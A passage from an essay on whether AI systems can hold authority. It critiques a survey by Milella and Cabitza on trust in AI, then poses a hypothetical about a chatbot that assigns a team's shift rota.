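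Milella and Cabitza say the effects are probably too small to make a noticeable difference in practice, and that their data can't show what causes what. They also acknowledge that their respondents were mostly young, all lived in Italy and answered hypothetical questions. Since the questions were about automated systems and AI in general, the results provide little evidence about how people treat a chatbot they have used every day for a year.

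A larger and better study of this kind could establish what people believe about AI and whom they would prefer to trust, but not that a system had a normative power. For example, an AI doesn't become a judge because a defendant would rather be tried by it. One survey question comes closer to authority. Respondents were asked what should happen if an AI system is consistently more accurate than the average expert at a high-risk task, and one option was that people should have the last word but may disagree only if they bring solid evidence. That rule would give the system's answer a status in the decision. But choosing this option only expresses a view about what the rule should be, and doesn't show that any hospital or court has adopted it.

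To find out whether Tom's chatbot has authority over the rota, a researcher would have to ask the six officers different questions. May Priya swap her Friday shift with someone outside the team without telling the others? If they say no, is that because the chatbot gave her the shift, or because they had all made Friday plans assuming she would be working?
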